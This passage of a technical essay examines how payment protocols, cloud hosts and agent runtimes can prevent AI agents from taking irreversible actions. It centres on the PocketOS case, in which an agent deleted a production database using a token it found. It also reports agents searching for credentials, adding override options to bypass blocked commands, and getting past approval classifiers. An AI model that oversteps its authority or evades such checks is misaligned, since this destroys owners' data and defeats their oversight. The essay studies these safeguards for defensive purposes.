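5. The merchant checks that the mandate matches the checkout it offered, then starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout.
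6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts that record success or an error.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes preventing prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) as infeasible. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires all verification to run in ordinary deterministic code. UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's signed terms, so the signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's signature. This binds the buyer and the merchant to the same terms, and each has supplied information that only it had.

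In terms of the five functions, the exact terms fix the target and extent, and the receipts report the outcome. The hash ties the authorisation to one checkout. None of this makes a payment reversible. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 does not specify how to resolve it.

The check also sometimes depends on a party on the agent's side. AP2 allows two sources of trust in the buyer's signature. An outside issuer, such as a bank, can give the buyer a credential for signing, or the agent's provider can sign with its own key after its trusted surface has obtained consent. In the second case, the merchant relies on the provider's assurance that the buyer consented, and the protocol requires the provider to keep the key out of the agent's reach. Saltzer and colleagues raised a similar objection to encryption inside the network, which forces users to trust the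 network with their keys.

AP2 currently defines mandates only for purchases, but notes that the same model could apply more generally. For the staging volume, the provider would sign a description of what it is about to delete, the owner would sign that description on a trusted surface, and the provider would refuse any deletion that didn't match. This is a preview followed by an approval, except that the provider can verify the owner's approval without relying on the runtime.

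The protocol is likely to change further. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, which will review and develop it.

### What the person actually signed

A valid signature proves that somebody approved certain terms, but those terms may not express what the person wanted. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) examine how this can happen in *Beyond the Mandate*. They list 48 threats to version 0.2 of the protocol and rate eight as high risk. No complete public deployment existed, so they demonstrated attacks on a system they built themselves. Their results show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

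Vague instructions are the most basic difficulty. A request has to be turned into specific terms before anyone can sign them, and in this protocol the agent drafts those terms. The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the buyer wants. Aviv and colleagues describe one threat in which the agent fills in missing limits itself instead of asking, which leaves the mandate too broad. An instruction like "Clean up the old staging volume" is too incomplete for anyone to check the draft against it. If the agent drafts "delete volume 22" and the owner signs it without ever having seen that number, the model's guess becomes the owner's decision.

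The difficulty grows when people sign in advance. To allow purchases while away, the buyer signs an *open mandate*, which sets limits instead of exact terms and names a key that belongs to the agent. The agent later uses that key to sign a *closed mandate* for a particular purchase, and the merchant and credential provider check it against the limits. The limits can cover the merchants, items, price, dates and total budget. A verifier that doesn't recognise one of the limits must reject the purchase.

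In one of AP2's examples, a buyer wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. A verifier can easily enforce the price, but "near the main stage" isn't one of the standard limits, so somebody would have to list the acceptable tickets beforehand or define a new kind of limit. Otherwise the agent could buy two seats at the back for $990 and pass every check.

AP2 reduces this risk by recommending that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. If a merchant or credential provider can't confirm that a purchase fits the limits, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the exact terms. The limits also cap the loss if the agent chooses badly.

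A cap works well for money because the worst loss is an amount the buyer chose. Deletions have no comparable unit of loss. An owner could sign a rule that lets the agent delete staging volumes of up to 50 GB that no server has used for 90 days, and the provider could verify that a volume met every condition. The volume "staging-2024" would qualify even if it held the company's only copy of its old tax records. For irreversible actions other than payments, terms set in advance are probably safe only where the person can name the exact objects or knows that everything within the limits is expendable.

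A person can also sign exact terms and still misunderstand them. In an example in AP2's documentation, the agent's request holds the text for the confirmation screen separately from the terms to be signed. If the two differ, the buyer signs terms that don't match what the screen showed. The trusted surface therefore has to compare them or build its display from the terms themselves.

An accurate display may not be enough to protect the buyer. In a scenario by Aviv and colleagues, a buyer asks for one camera at no more than $50. A dishonest merchant supplies misleading terms, and an earlier change has weakened the agent's own check on consent. The screen accurately shows a ceiling of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money, but describes both as leeway for the checkout. The buyer signs, all the signatures are valid, and the merchant charges $80.

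Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, show clearly when the payee is unrestricted, and reject a ceiling above the buyer's limit. The surface can enforce that limit only if it received it directly from the buyer. If the limit came through the agent, the surface would be comparing the agent's draft with the agent's account of what the buyer said.

For the staging volume, the provider could sign the size, the time of the last write and the list of attached servers, and the owner's screen could show these facts separately from anything the agent wrote. A label such as "test data only" would still be the agent's description, which the provider cannot confirm.

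## What can only the service protect against?

A preview or a signed approval protects the owner only if the agent's request passes through it. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, sent a deletion request straight to the company's cloud host, using a key it had found in a file. The outcome then depended on how the host handled the request.

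### The PocketOS deletion

The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the afternoon of Friday 24 April like this:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment. The runtime was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
2. Some login details didn't match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
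3. It searched for an API token, a secret string that a program sends with a request to show that it may make it. It found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one request, which called an operation named `volumeDelete` and gave the volume's identifier.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it.

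The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

He also asked the agent why it had done this and published its reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model can write a plausible explanation regardless of what led to its action, so the reply is weak evidence of the cause.

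Railway recovered the data on Sunday, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Two days later, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their accounts, had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since given the API the same grace period (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*, 2026).

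The two sides agree on most of the events but differ on three points:

| Point | PocketOS's founder | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every token is "effectively root", with no way to limit it | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
| The backups | Railway kept them in the volume, so they were deleted too | They only looked unavailable, and Railway had other copies off-site |
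| The rescue | No answer on recovery after more than 30 hours | Data restored within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact |

Both are partly right about the backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide to protecting databases, still says that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so Crane was right about the copies he could reach. Railway also kept copies for disasters such as a data-centre fire, and those were outside his control.

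The accounts of the rescue are harder to reconcile. On Saturday, Crane wrote that he had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted Cooper's reply. After the recovery, Crane said that Cooper had stepped in "the moment he found out", according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Cooper also counts the 30 minutes from when he connected with Crane. Either way, PocketOS was without its data for about two days.

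PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had used the same API operation to delete a volume and chosen the wrong one of two. In *Postgress volume lost*, that customer (antjanlaban, 2026) asked for any surviving copy, and a Railway employee answered that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. Both deletions were therefore irreversible actions under the tool contract in force, even if a copy existed somewhere.

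### One rule for every caller

A safeguard on the company's side covers only the requests that pass through it. For example, the runtime could require approval for a tool called "delete volume" but fail to recognise a deletion sent with curl, the general program for web requests that the PocketOS agent used. A request might also come from a colleague's script or from somebody who has stolen the token, with no agent involved. All of these requests reach the host, so a rule that the host enforces at the moment of deletion applies to every caller.

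Railway had a suitable grace period but applied it only in the dashboard. The employee who answered antjanlaban explained that the dashboard queued a volume for deletion and emailed a restoration link, while the API bypassed this process. The dashboard was in effect one more client, so its grace period protected only the people who used it. For a grace period to apply to every client, the host has to build it into the operation that erases the data, which the dashboard, the API and every other route must use.

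Railway's limits on which projects a person can see apply equally in the dashboard, the API, the command line and the tools it offers to agents. Abdelwahab claims that an agent using those tools can't "go rogue" because Railway defines them in advance. That holds only if the agent has no other way to access Railway, and the PocketOS agent found one on disk.

During the grace period, Railway freezes a deleted volume, so nobody can attach it to a server or read its files. It emails the account's administrators a link to restore the volume, according to a reply in the Railway forum thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*.

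The email matters as much as the delay. An agent that deletes a volume to fix a login problem may carry on as though the deletion had helped, so someone else needs to be told. One customer, thwu1 (2026), reported in *My claude code deleted the whole project, is it possible to recover* that an agent had deleted a whole project and that no email arrived, though it isn't clear from the thread why the email was missing.

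Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so a 48-hour period would have been enough for him. Another company might not notice a loss on Friday afternoon until Monday, after the period had ended on Sunday. A host could avoid this by making the period longer or counting only working days.

A grace period also has to cover every operation that destroys data, and it is easy to miss one. Railway customers can wipe a volume, which empties it without deleting it. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked about a replaced volume and was told that the 48-hour grace period applied if the customer had deleted the volume but not if they had wiped it. Buckets, another kind of storage, had a deletion period, but customers could not cancel it from the dashboard until Railway (2026) added a way to restore buckets in August.

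### What else a deletion destroys

The PocketOS agent had the volume's identifier, which didn't show what was on the volume or what depended on it, but Railway's records did. At the moment of deletion, a host has current records of which servers use a volume and which backups depend on it, while a list that the runtime fetched earlier may be out of date.

The host can use these records to warn the caller or refuse the deletion. Crane wanted a warning that named the service using the volume. Akamai, another host, tells customers in *Delete a volume* that they can't delete a volume while it is moving to a new location. A host could also refuse to delete any volume attached to a running server, so that the caller would have to detach it first.

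A stricter measure is *deletion protection*, a setting that stops the service from deleting an item until somebody turns the setting off. It works against an agent only if the agent's token doesn't have permission to turn it off. Otherwise the agent needs two calls instead of one, and an agent determined to finish its job will probably make both.

Hosts can also separate an item from its backups. In the PocketOS case, one request deleted a volume and, through what Abdelwahab calls a cascading delete, its backups. Railway now delays deleting the backups too. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a more thorough separation for one storage service, which keeps backups in a separate vault. Customers can therefore restore them to a new volume after losing the old one, and an option prevents anyone from deleting them.

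*What happens when you delete everything?* (Qualls, 2026) describes a similar design at Upsun, a host that competes with Railway. Upsun stores backups apart from the systems they protect. When a customer deletes a whole project, Upsun also takes a final backup and keeps it for between seven days and six months. The post is an advertisement by Upsun's director of product marketing, but the design addresses the right problem, because a backup can't protect against a mistaken request that also destroys the backup.

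### What a token permits

When a request arrives, the host looks up its token and refuses the request if the token doesn't cover it. A token can be limited by which resources it reaches, which operations it allows and how long it works. PocketOS needed a token that allowed only domain changes.

Railway's tokens mostly limit which resources a program can reach. According to Abdelwahab, an account token reaches everything its owner can reach, a workspace token reaches one team's projects, and a project token can be limited to a single environment, such as staging. Railway's *Public API* adds that a program using OAuth, which lets users grant access to outside applications, gets only the permissions the user approved.

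So Crane was wrong that Railway offered no narrower tokens, but his complaint was partly fair. A token for staging alone would probably have stopped the agent from deleting production data. But if PocketOS had needed the agent to manage domains in production, a project token for that environment would still have given it access to the production volume, because Railway's description of these tokens mentions no limits on which operations they allow.

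Other services also set separate permissions for different kinds of resource. At Akamai, deleting a volume requires permission to read and write volumes, so a token for domains alone could not do it. But the same permission covers creating and deleting volumes, so an agent that only needs to create them can also delete them. It would be safer to require a separate permission for irreversible actions such as deletion.

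The runtime can't reliably enforce a token's limits, because the token works for whoever sends it. Limits set only in the runtime's configuration don't apply when another program uses the token. The company still has to specify the limits, since only it knows that the token is for domains. Reed and colleagues distinguish between who provides a rule and which machine runs it. By that distinction, PocketOS should have chosen the limits and Railway should have enforced them.

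Abdelwahab accepts that Railway made the choice harder than it should have been. The form for creating a token didn't make the levels of access clear, and the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. A safer default would be a token that can't delete anything until its owner adds that permission.

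### When the request is valid but wrong

The host can't use any of these measures to determine whether a deletion was intentional. When antjanlaban deleted the wrong volume, the token was valid, the volume existed, and the customer did want to delete a volume, but the host had no record of which of the two volumes was expendable.

A confirmation step seems to help, and Crane asks for one that an agent cannot complete by itself. His first suggestion is to make the caller type the volume's name. This slows down a person, who may notice the word "production" while typing it, but an agent can look up the name and send it. His other suggestions, a text message or an email, are better because they reach a person outside the agent's control. (How well people judge such requests is a question about approval prompts in general.)

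An agent can bypass a command-line tool's confirmation if it can supply the confirmation itself. Madden (2026) writes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that when a tool blocks a dangerous command, the error message often names the option that overrides the block. An agent trying to complete a task then adds that option. Madden attributes one case to this, in which an agent asked to change a single field dropped 87 tables.

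The host's own records can reduce the problem but not solve it. The host could treat a volume in active use as riskier than an idle one, but the idle one may hold the only copy of something important, and the busy one may be in use only for a load test that the owner wants to stop.

### Customers who meant it

A grace period burdens every customer who deletes something on purpose. Saltzer and colleagues warned that a function placed in a lower layer shared by many applications also burdens the applications that don't need it.

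In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous customer deleted an application and tried to install it again. Railway refused because the old volume still counted towards the customer's allowance. The forum answer was that customers can't force the deletion themselves during the 48-hour grace period. Another customer, ddsna, had hit a ten-volume limit in the same way, well before the PocketOS incident.

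*Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, from the computer vision tools company Roboflow, describes a way around this. Items deleted through the dashboard, the API or the command line go to a trash folder for 30 days, but users can empty the trash immediately. This removes the burden, but an agent that can empty the trash can still destroy the data in two calls. Requiring a separate permission for emptying the trash, and leaving it out of the agent's token, would prevent this while still letting customers erase data quickly.

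Storage costs are a weaker objection, at least for small companies. Railway offers *point-in-time recovery*, which logs every change to a database so that a customer can restore it to any moment in the past few weeks. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* estimates a few gigabytes of compressed log per day for a database under steady use. At 3 GB a day for four weeks, the log reaches 84 GB and costs about $1.26 a month at Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte. Full backups and network charges add to this, and the total is no longer trivial for a company with thousands of large databases.

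Duties to erase data are more troublesome. A promise to a client or a privacy law may require a company to erase certain records by a certain date. If the company knows that its host keeps deleted records for another 48 hours, it can delete them earlier, but it can't plan around a copy it doesn't know about. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up any. Those copies saved PocketOS, but they also mean that a "permanent" deletion may have left data behind. A tool contract should therefore state how long the customer can undo each deletion and when the last copy will be gone.

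### A deletion inside the database

In May 2026, a business that runs science classes for children lost its bookings and financial records at Railway after someone or something ran DROP SCHEMA CASCADE, a database command that deletes a named group of tables and everything that depends on them. The customer, docrocket-mad, cited Abdelwahab's post in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and asked for the same rescue that PocketOS had received.

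The two cases were different. PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume, which Railway could restore. This time the volume was intact and working, but a valid command had run inside the database, and Railway could not reverse individual commands unless the customer had set up backups.

The host stores the blocks of data that the database program, here Postgres, writes to its disk. To the host, dropping a table looks much like any other writing. Postgres knows that it has dropped a table, but the host doesn't. What looks like one service from the customer's side is really two, and each can undo only the actions that it can recognise:

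| What happened | Who can recognise it | What can bring the data back at Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody deleted the volume | The host | The restoration link, for 48 hours |
| Somebody wiped the volume | The host | A copy kept outside the volume, since its own backups go too |
| Somebody dropped a schema | The database program | Volume backups or point-in-time recovery, if the customer had turned them on |
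| Somebody deleted the whole project | The host | Undoing the deletion within 48 hours, then only a copy kept outside the project |

Point-in-time recovery suits recovering a dropped schema because it works from the database's own log. The customer chooses a moment just before the command ran. Railway then creates a second database, loads the last full backup from before that moment and replays the logged changes up to it. The original stays as it is, so the customer can compare the two and copy back what is missing. But the feature is off by default, and it can't restore the database to a time before it was turned on.

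The customer, docrocket-mad, ended the thread with the fair criticism that Railway's post about PocketOS had arguably made the host seem to protect against more than it did. The M.I.T. programmers had likewise assumed that their gateway checksums protected against more than they did. Before relying on a service's undo feature, a company should ask which program carries out the action it fears, and whether that program or the one beneath it offers the undo.

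Even the database can lack the information needed to recognise a harmful change. If an agent sets every booking to "cancelled", Postgres records a valid change to some rows. Only the booking application could apply the rule that a rental firm never cancels all its bookings in one second.

### Who should have stopped the deletion?

Madden argues that cases like these are tool failures, not agent failures. He works for Prisma, which makes software for managing databases, and he acknowledges that older versions of its program had a command that wiped the whole database. The program even suggested this command when it reached a state it couldn't handle. Abdelwahab made a similar argument before the PocketOS incident, blaming accidental deletions on cloud tools rather than on people's lack of skill.

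Prisma removes dangerous commands instead of adding warnings, so version 8 has no command for wiping the database. It also marks each database with the version of its structure. Every *migration*, a set of commands that changes the structure, specifies the version it starts from. If an agent points a migration at the wrong database, the versions will usually differ and the program will stop before changing anything. When a change would destroy data, the caller can accept only specific listed losses, such as one column, rather than whatever the command deletes.

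These changes are good and would prevent many accidents by agents that use Prisma. But no tool can stop a program that holds the database's password from connecting directly and running any command. Madden makes this point himself, and it is the best reply to the larger claim. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it called the API with curl. To address this, Prisma plans to move the safeguard from the client's tool into the service by running migrations on its own servers, so that the agent never holds the password.

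Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They argue that software on one computer can affect another only through an API, so an agent can do nothing without the other side's cooperation. In their example, a historian asks an agent to buy any book on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. A price war between two sellers' pricing programs has raised the cheapest copy to $24 million. The agent orders it, but the card company declines the purchase because the price exceeds her credit limit. If a large payment is within her limit, her bank can alert her to it, and she can dispute it afterwards.

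They also argue that nobody in the chain profits from mistaken purchases. Sellers and banks can turn away an agent whose orders lead to too many disputes, so the agent's maker has a reason to reduce disputes.

All of this depends on what the API refuses. The card company could enforce a limit and reverse payments because banks and merchants had spent decades building ways to do both. Railway's API carried out a request that destroyed a company's data. The incentives to fix this also worked slowly. When antjanlaban lost a database through the same operation, the employee who replied pointed to the documentation, and Railway changed the API only after Crane's post had spread widely. Desai and Riedl consider what happens outside commerce, but they mainly discuss training models not to produce harmful content, which does little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong volume while trying to help.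 Their payment example is most useful for showing what a database host should offer: a limit set in advance, an alert to the owner and a way to undo the action.

Another view is that a host should do what an authorised caller asks. Cooper's first reply to Crane was that the deletion shouldn't have been possible, but Qualls also quotes him saying that "if you (or your agent) authenticate, and call delete, we will honor that request." A serious argument for this view is that automated build and deployment scripts have long relied on requests taking effect when they arrive, as Abdelwahab points out. A host that tried to guess which deletions its customers wanted would sometimes guess wrong, so nobody could write a dependable program for it.

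A valid token shows only that the caller holds the token. The host can honour a deletion request without making the deletion final at once. With a grace period, the volume goes out of use immediately, as the caller asked, and the host doesn't have to guess whether the caller meant it. The caller gives up the immediate release of the space, which matters to some customers, but the host could still offer that under a separate permission.

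The service then also has to change its reply to the caller. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the customer meirelon reported that Railway's API had confirmed a deletion although the volume was still there. A volume in a grace period would look the same to a caller who didn't know about the delay. A person might take this for a failure and try again, and an agent might look for a more forceful way to delete the volume. A reply such as "deletion scheduled, data erased on Sunday at 16:00, restore before then" would prevent the confusion.

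## What can only the agent runtime protect against?

Unlike the host that receives a valid deletion request, the agent runtime has a record of what led to the request, because the user's messages, the text the model reads and the agent's calls to every service pass through the runtime. In the PocketOS case, that record would have shown a routine staging job, a failed login and a search for a token, but no instruction to delete anything.

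Anthropic logs cases in which its own agents overstep. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's report on its coding agent, describes several. The table pairs three of them with the requests a service would probably receive.

| What the user asked for | What the agent did | What the service would receive |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Listed the lines of work on the shared code server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern | Valid requests to delete branches |
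| "Cancel my job" | Picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | A valid request to delete a job |
| A task that ran into a login error | Searched settings files for other tokens | A request with a valid token |

Each mistake happened on the way from the user's words to the agent's request. To catch it, a check needs both.

The runtime can also record where an instruction came from. If an agent forwards a folder of invoices to a stranger, the mail server gets the same request whether the owner asked for it or the agent read the instruction in somebody's email. The runtime can tell the owner's messages apart from text that a tool returned. This gets harder when the owner says "read my emails and do the to-dos". *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) leaves that problem open.

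### Two harmless calls that leak a key

Adam and colleagues, a group at Brown University, give an example in which no single call looks wrong:

1. A user asks the agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from another one.
2. The agent copies the file, which contains a private API key.
3. The user asks the agent to publish the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code.
4. The agent runs Git, the program that uploads the code, and the key goes out with everything else.

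They saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The copy stayed on the user's own computer, and the user had asked for the upload. GitHub could search uploads for strings that look like keys, but it has no record that the file came from another project. The owner can cancel a key that strangers have read, but nobody can make it secret again.

Adam and colleagues propose that the runtime choose a separate set of rules for each tool call when the agent makes it. A program first analyses the tool's code and lists the kinds of effect it can have, such as writing files or sending data over the network. The tool's developer then wraps each effect in a small sandbox that checks it against the rules just before it happens. Once the project contains a key, the rules for the Git call can hide the file containing it and still let the rest be published.

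They tested a prototype on recorded sessions from three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. It allowed all three harmless versions and blocked all three harmful ones. A single sandbox around all the tools, with fixed rules, blocked only one harmful version and also blocked one harmless version. Six cases are enough to show that the idea can work, but too few to show how often it would. They also gave the prototype its rules ready-made, so they didn't test the hard part, which is deciding from a conversation what a tool call may do.

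The scheme also needs tool developers to add the sandboxes, and the runtime needs proof that a remote server runs the code that the program analysed. For web services, the prototype can only allow or block a whole domain, so it can't let an agent read posts on a social network while stopping it from publishing any, unless the network describes what its requests do or helps enforce the rules.

### Asking before each change

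A runtime without such rules can ask the user. *SABER* (2025) proposes to do so only before *mutating* actions, which change something outside the agent, such as cancelling a booking. They made up 14–18% of steps in the customer-service tasks it examined, or about one in six. The safeguard works like this:

1. The main model proposes a tool call, and a second model decides whether the call would change anything.
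2. If it would, the second model reminds the main model of the rules that apply. It also describes the call to the user in plain language, with its preconditions and intended effects.
3. The user confirms or objects.
4. The main model makes the call or revises it.

The second model also summarises older parts of the conversation, so that a long series of confirmations doesn't crowd out the task.

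The main test was τ-Bench, in which simulated customers ask an agent to change flights or exchange goods. *SABER* also includes a corrected version, because some of the official answers broke the benchmark's own rules. The table shows the share of tasks that the open-weight model Qwen3-Thinking completed.

| Tasks | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3% | 63.3% |
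| Retail, original | 64.3% | 71.6% |
| Airline, corrected | 58.5% | 78.2% |
| Retail, corrected | 66.9% | 77.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 gained about 5 percentage points on each original set, and GPT-5 gained 17.3 on airline tasks and 3.1 on retail. Tested separately, reminders and confirmations each added about 10 points on airline tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with no user to ask, reminders alone added about 4 points.

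These gains are large for a method that needs no retraining, but the evaluation measured completed tasks, not prevented disasters. The user who confirmed the actions was also a language model, which had access to the task's instructions and didn't tire as a person would.

The design also doesn't tie the user's answer to the exact request that follows, the way a signed mandate or a single-use approval would. After the user answers, the safeguard lets the next action run without asking again, so that confirmations can't stall the agent. This weakness matters more for irreversible actions.

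The description that the user reads also depends on the service for facts such as which servers are using a volume.

### How carefully do people read the prompts?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. The testers did coding work in a test environment, and at one point the text of a prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

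The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts, therefore seems real. But it can't be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers missed the command even early in a session. The testers' own code wasn't at risk, which may have made them less careful than an owner would be. Anthropic also had an automatic replacement for these prompts to promote.

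Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of single requests. Many of those rejections are probably about the approach rather than its danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

If an agent asked for confirmation once every six steps, its user would reach the fiftieth prompt after about 300 steps. By their fiftieth prompt, the testers were catching one dangerous command in twenty. Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's earlier study, so a runtime that asked only about those would prompt the user two or three times in 300 calls. That seems a much better use of the user's attention, provided the runtime can tell which actions are irreversible.

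### Letting a model approve

Anthropic's replacement is *auto mode*, in which a *classifier*, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, answers most prompts in the user's place. In the original version, a call went through these steps:

1. The runtime allows reading, searching and edits to files inside the project without asking the classifier.
2. For any other call, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
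3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier looks at the call again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the runtime turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and withholds tool results because they may contain hostile instructions.

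| What Anthropic tested | Error counted | Quick answer only | Both looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by its employees | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for mistaken deletions, but it comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

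The second look removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. That tradeoff suits everyday coding, where an interruption does more harm than most mistakes. For irreversible actions, a designer could skip the second look and ask the user whenever the quick first check would block the action. The user would get more needless questions, but only about a small share of calls.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, so using both on every command would have stopped 943. A careful owner reviewing a rare and important request might catch more of what auto mode misses.

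Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Results on other requests can be far worse. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of a separate test, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority in 128 scenarios and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The miss rate was high partly because many actions never reached the classifier, but auto mode also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions of the kind the classifier does check. The scenarios varied how many objects a request could affect and how risky the environment was, so they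 tested the judgement about consent that Anthropic had found hardest. A company therefore can't assume that a published miss rate applies to its own requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The classifier also fails to account for a command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had asked for exactly those commands. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment. The other updated a database but also dropped three of its tables. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. The report on the second command showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough reason to block it. The sandbox added about half a second to each command that the approver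 allowed.

A rehearsal like this works only for things the runtime can copy. The runtime can try out a change to a local database file, but it needs a preview from the host to test a change to a cloud database. Some runtimes let the approver look up more facts. The reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can read relevant files before it decides, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes. Anthropic has since started showing its own classifier the current state of the code before commands that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private, which would help with the leaked key.

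### Holding effects back until the task is done

Atomix, the runtime by Mohammadi and colleagues that holds back irreversible effects until the whole task is ready, relies on *adapters*, small wrappers around each tool that state what a call affects and whether anyone can reverse it. Their example is an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation:

1. The runtime makes the three reservations at once, because it can cancel them later. It holds the email and gives the agent a receipt that says "queued".
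2. When the agent has finished its calls, the runtime closes the group so that nothing more can join it.
3. It waits until no earlier work on the same reservations is unfinished.
4. If everything succeeded, it sends the email. If the flight booking failed, it cancels the hotel and the car and discards the email.

In one test, Mohammadi and colleagues had agents try to send 500 emails that should not have gone out, because a step had failed or the plan had changed. The Atomix runtime released none of them, and in a matching test it delivered all 500 valid emails. A runtime that only compensated afterwards let out 400 invalid emails, and one that restored a saved checkpoint and tried again let out 200. Two other ways of holding emails also stopped all 500, but they needed more code for each tool.

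They also injected faults into 30% of tool calls while agents did retail tasks from τ-Bench. With Atomix, agents finished 57% of the tasks and left no stray effects. With six of the alternatives, they finished between 0% and 7%. With the checkpoint method they finished 53%, which is not a real difference from Atomix's 57% given only 30 tasks each.

These results depend on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the irreversible emails, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. Atomix also doesn't check whether sending an email is a good idea. If the agent addresses the confirmation to the wrong person and every step succeeds, the email still goes out unless the company adds a check before the commit.

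Chen's system, Cordon, adds such a check. The runtime puts file changes in a private copy of the workspace and messages in an outbox, and it tracks which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. In Chen's example, an agent reads a log that contains an API key, summarises it and prepares a message to the team's chat. Even if the message no longer contains the key in its original form, the runtime can trace the message back to the log and hold it.

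Chen tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. Without protection, all 45 effects occurred. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 beforehand, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The same team built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon was designed to detect, which makes the result less impressive. On ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. When a person had to approve the risky step, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

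Neither system can give the agent the result of an effect it is still holding. While a payment waits in the outbox, no confirmation number exists, so the agent can't use one in its next step. Holding effects therefore suits an email at the end of a task better than a purchase in the middle.

The service's terms also limit what a runtime can reverse. The hotel may charge for the cancellation, and its staff may already have acted on the booking. If a task ends with two irreversible actions at different services, the runtime has to release one first, and the second may fail after the first has taken effect. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no runtime can prevent this, because only the services can offer the prepare step that two-phase commit requires.

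### Can a runtime make its own undo?

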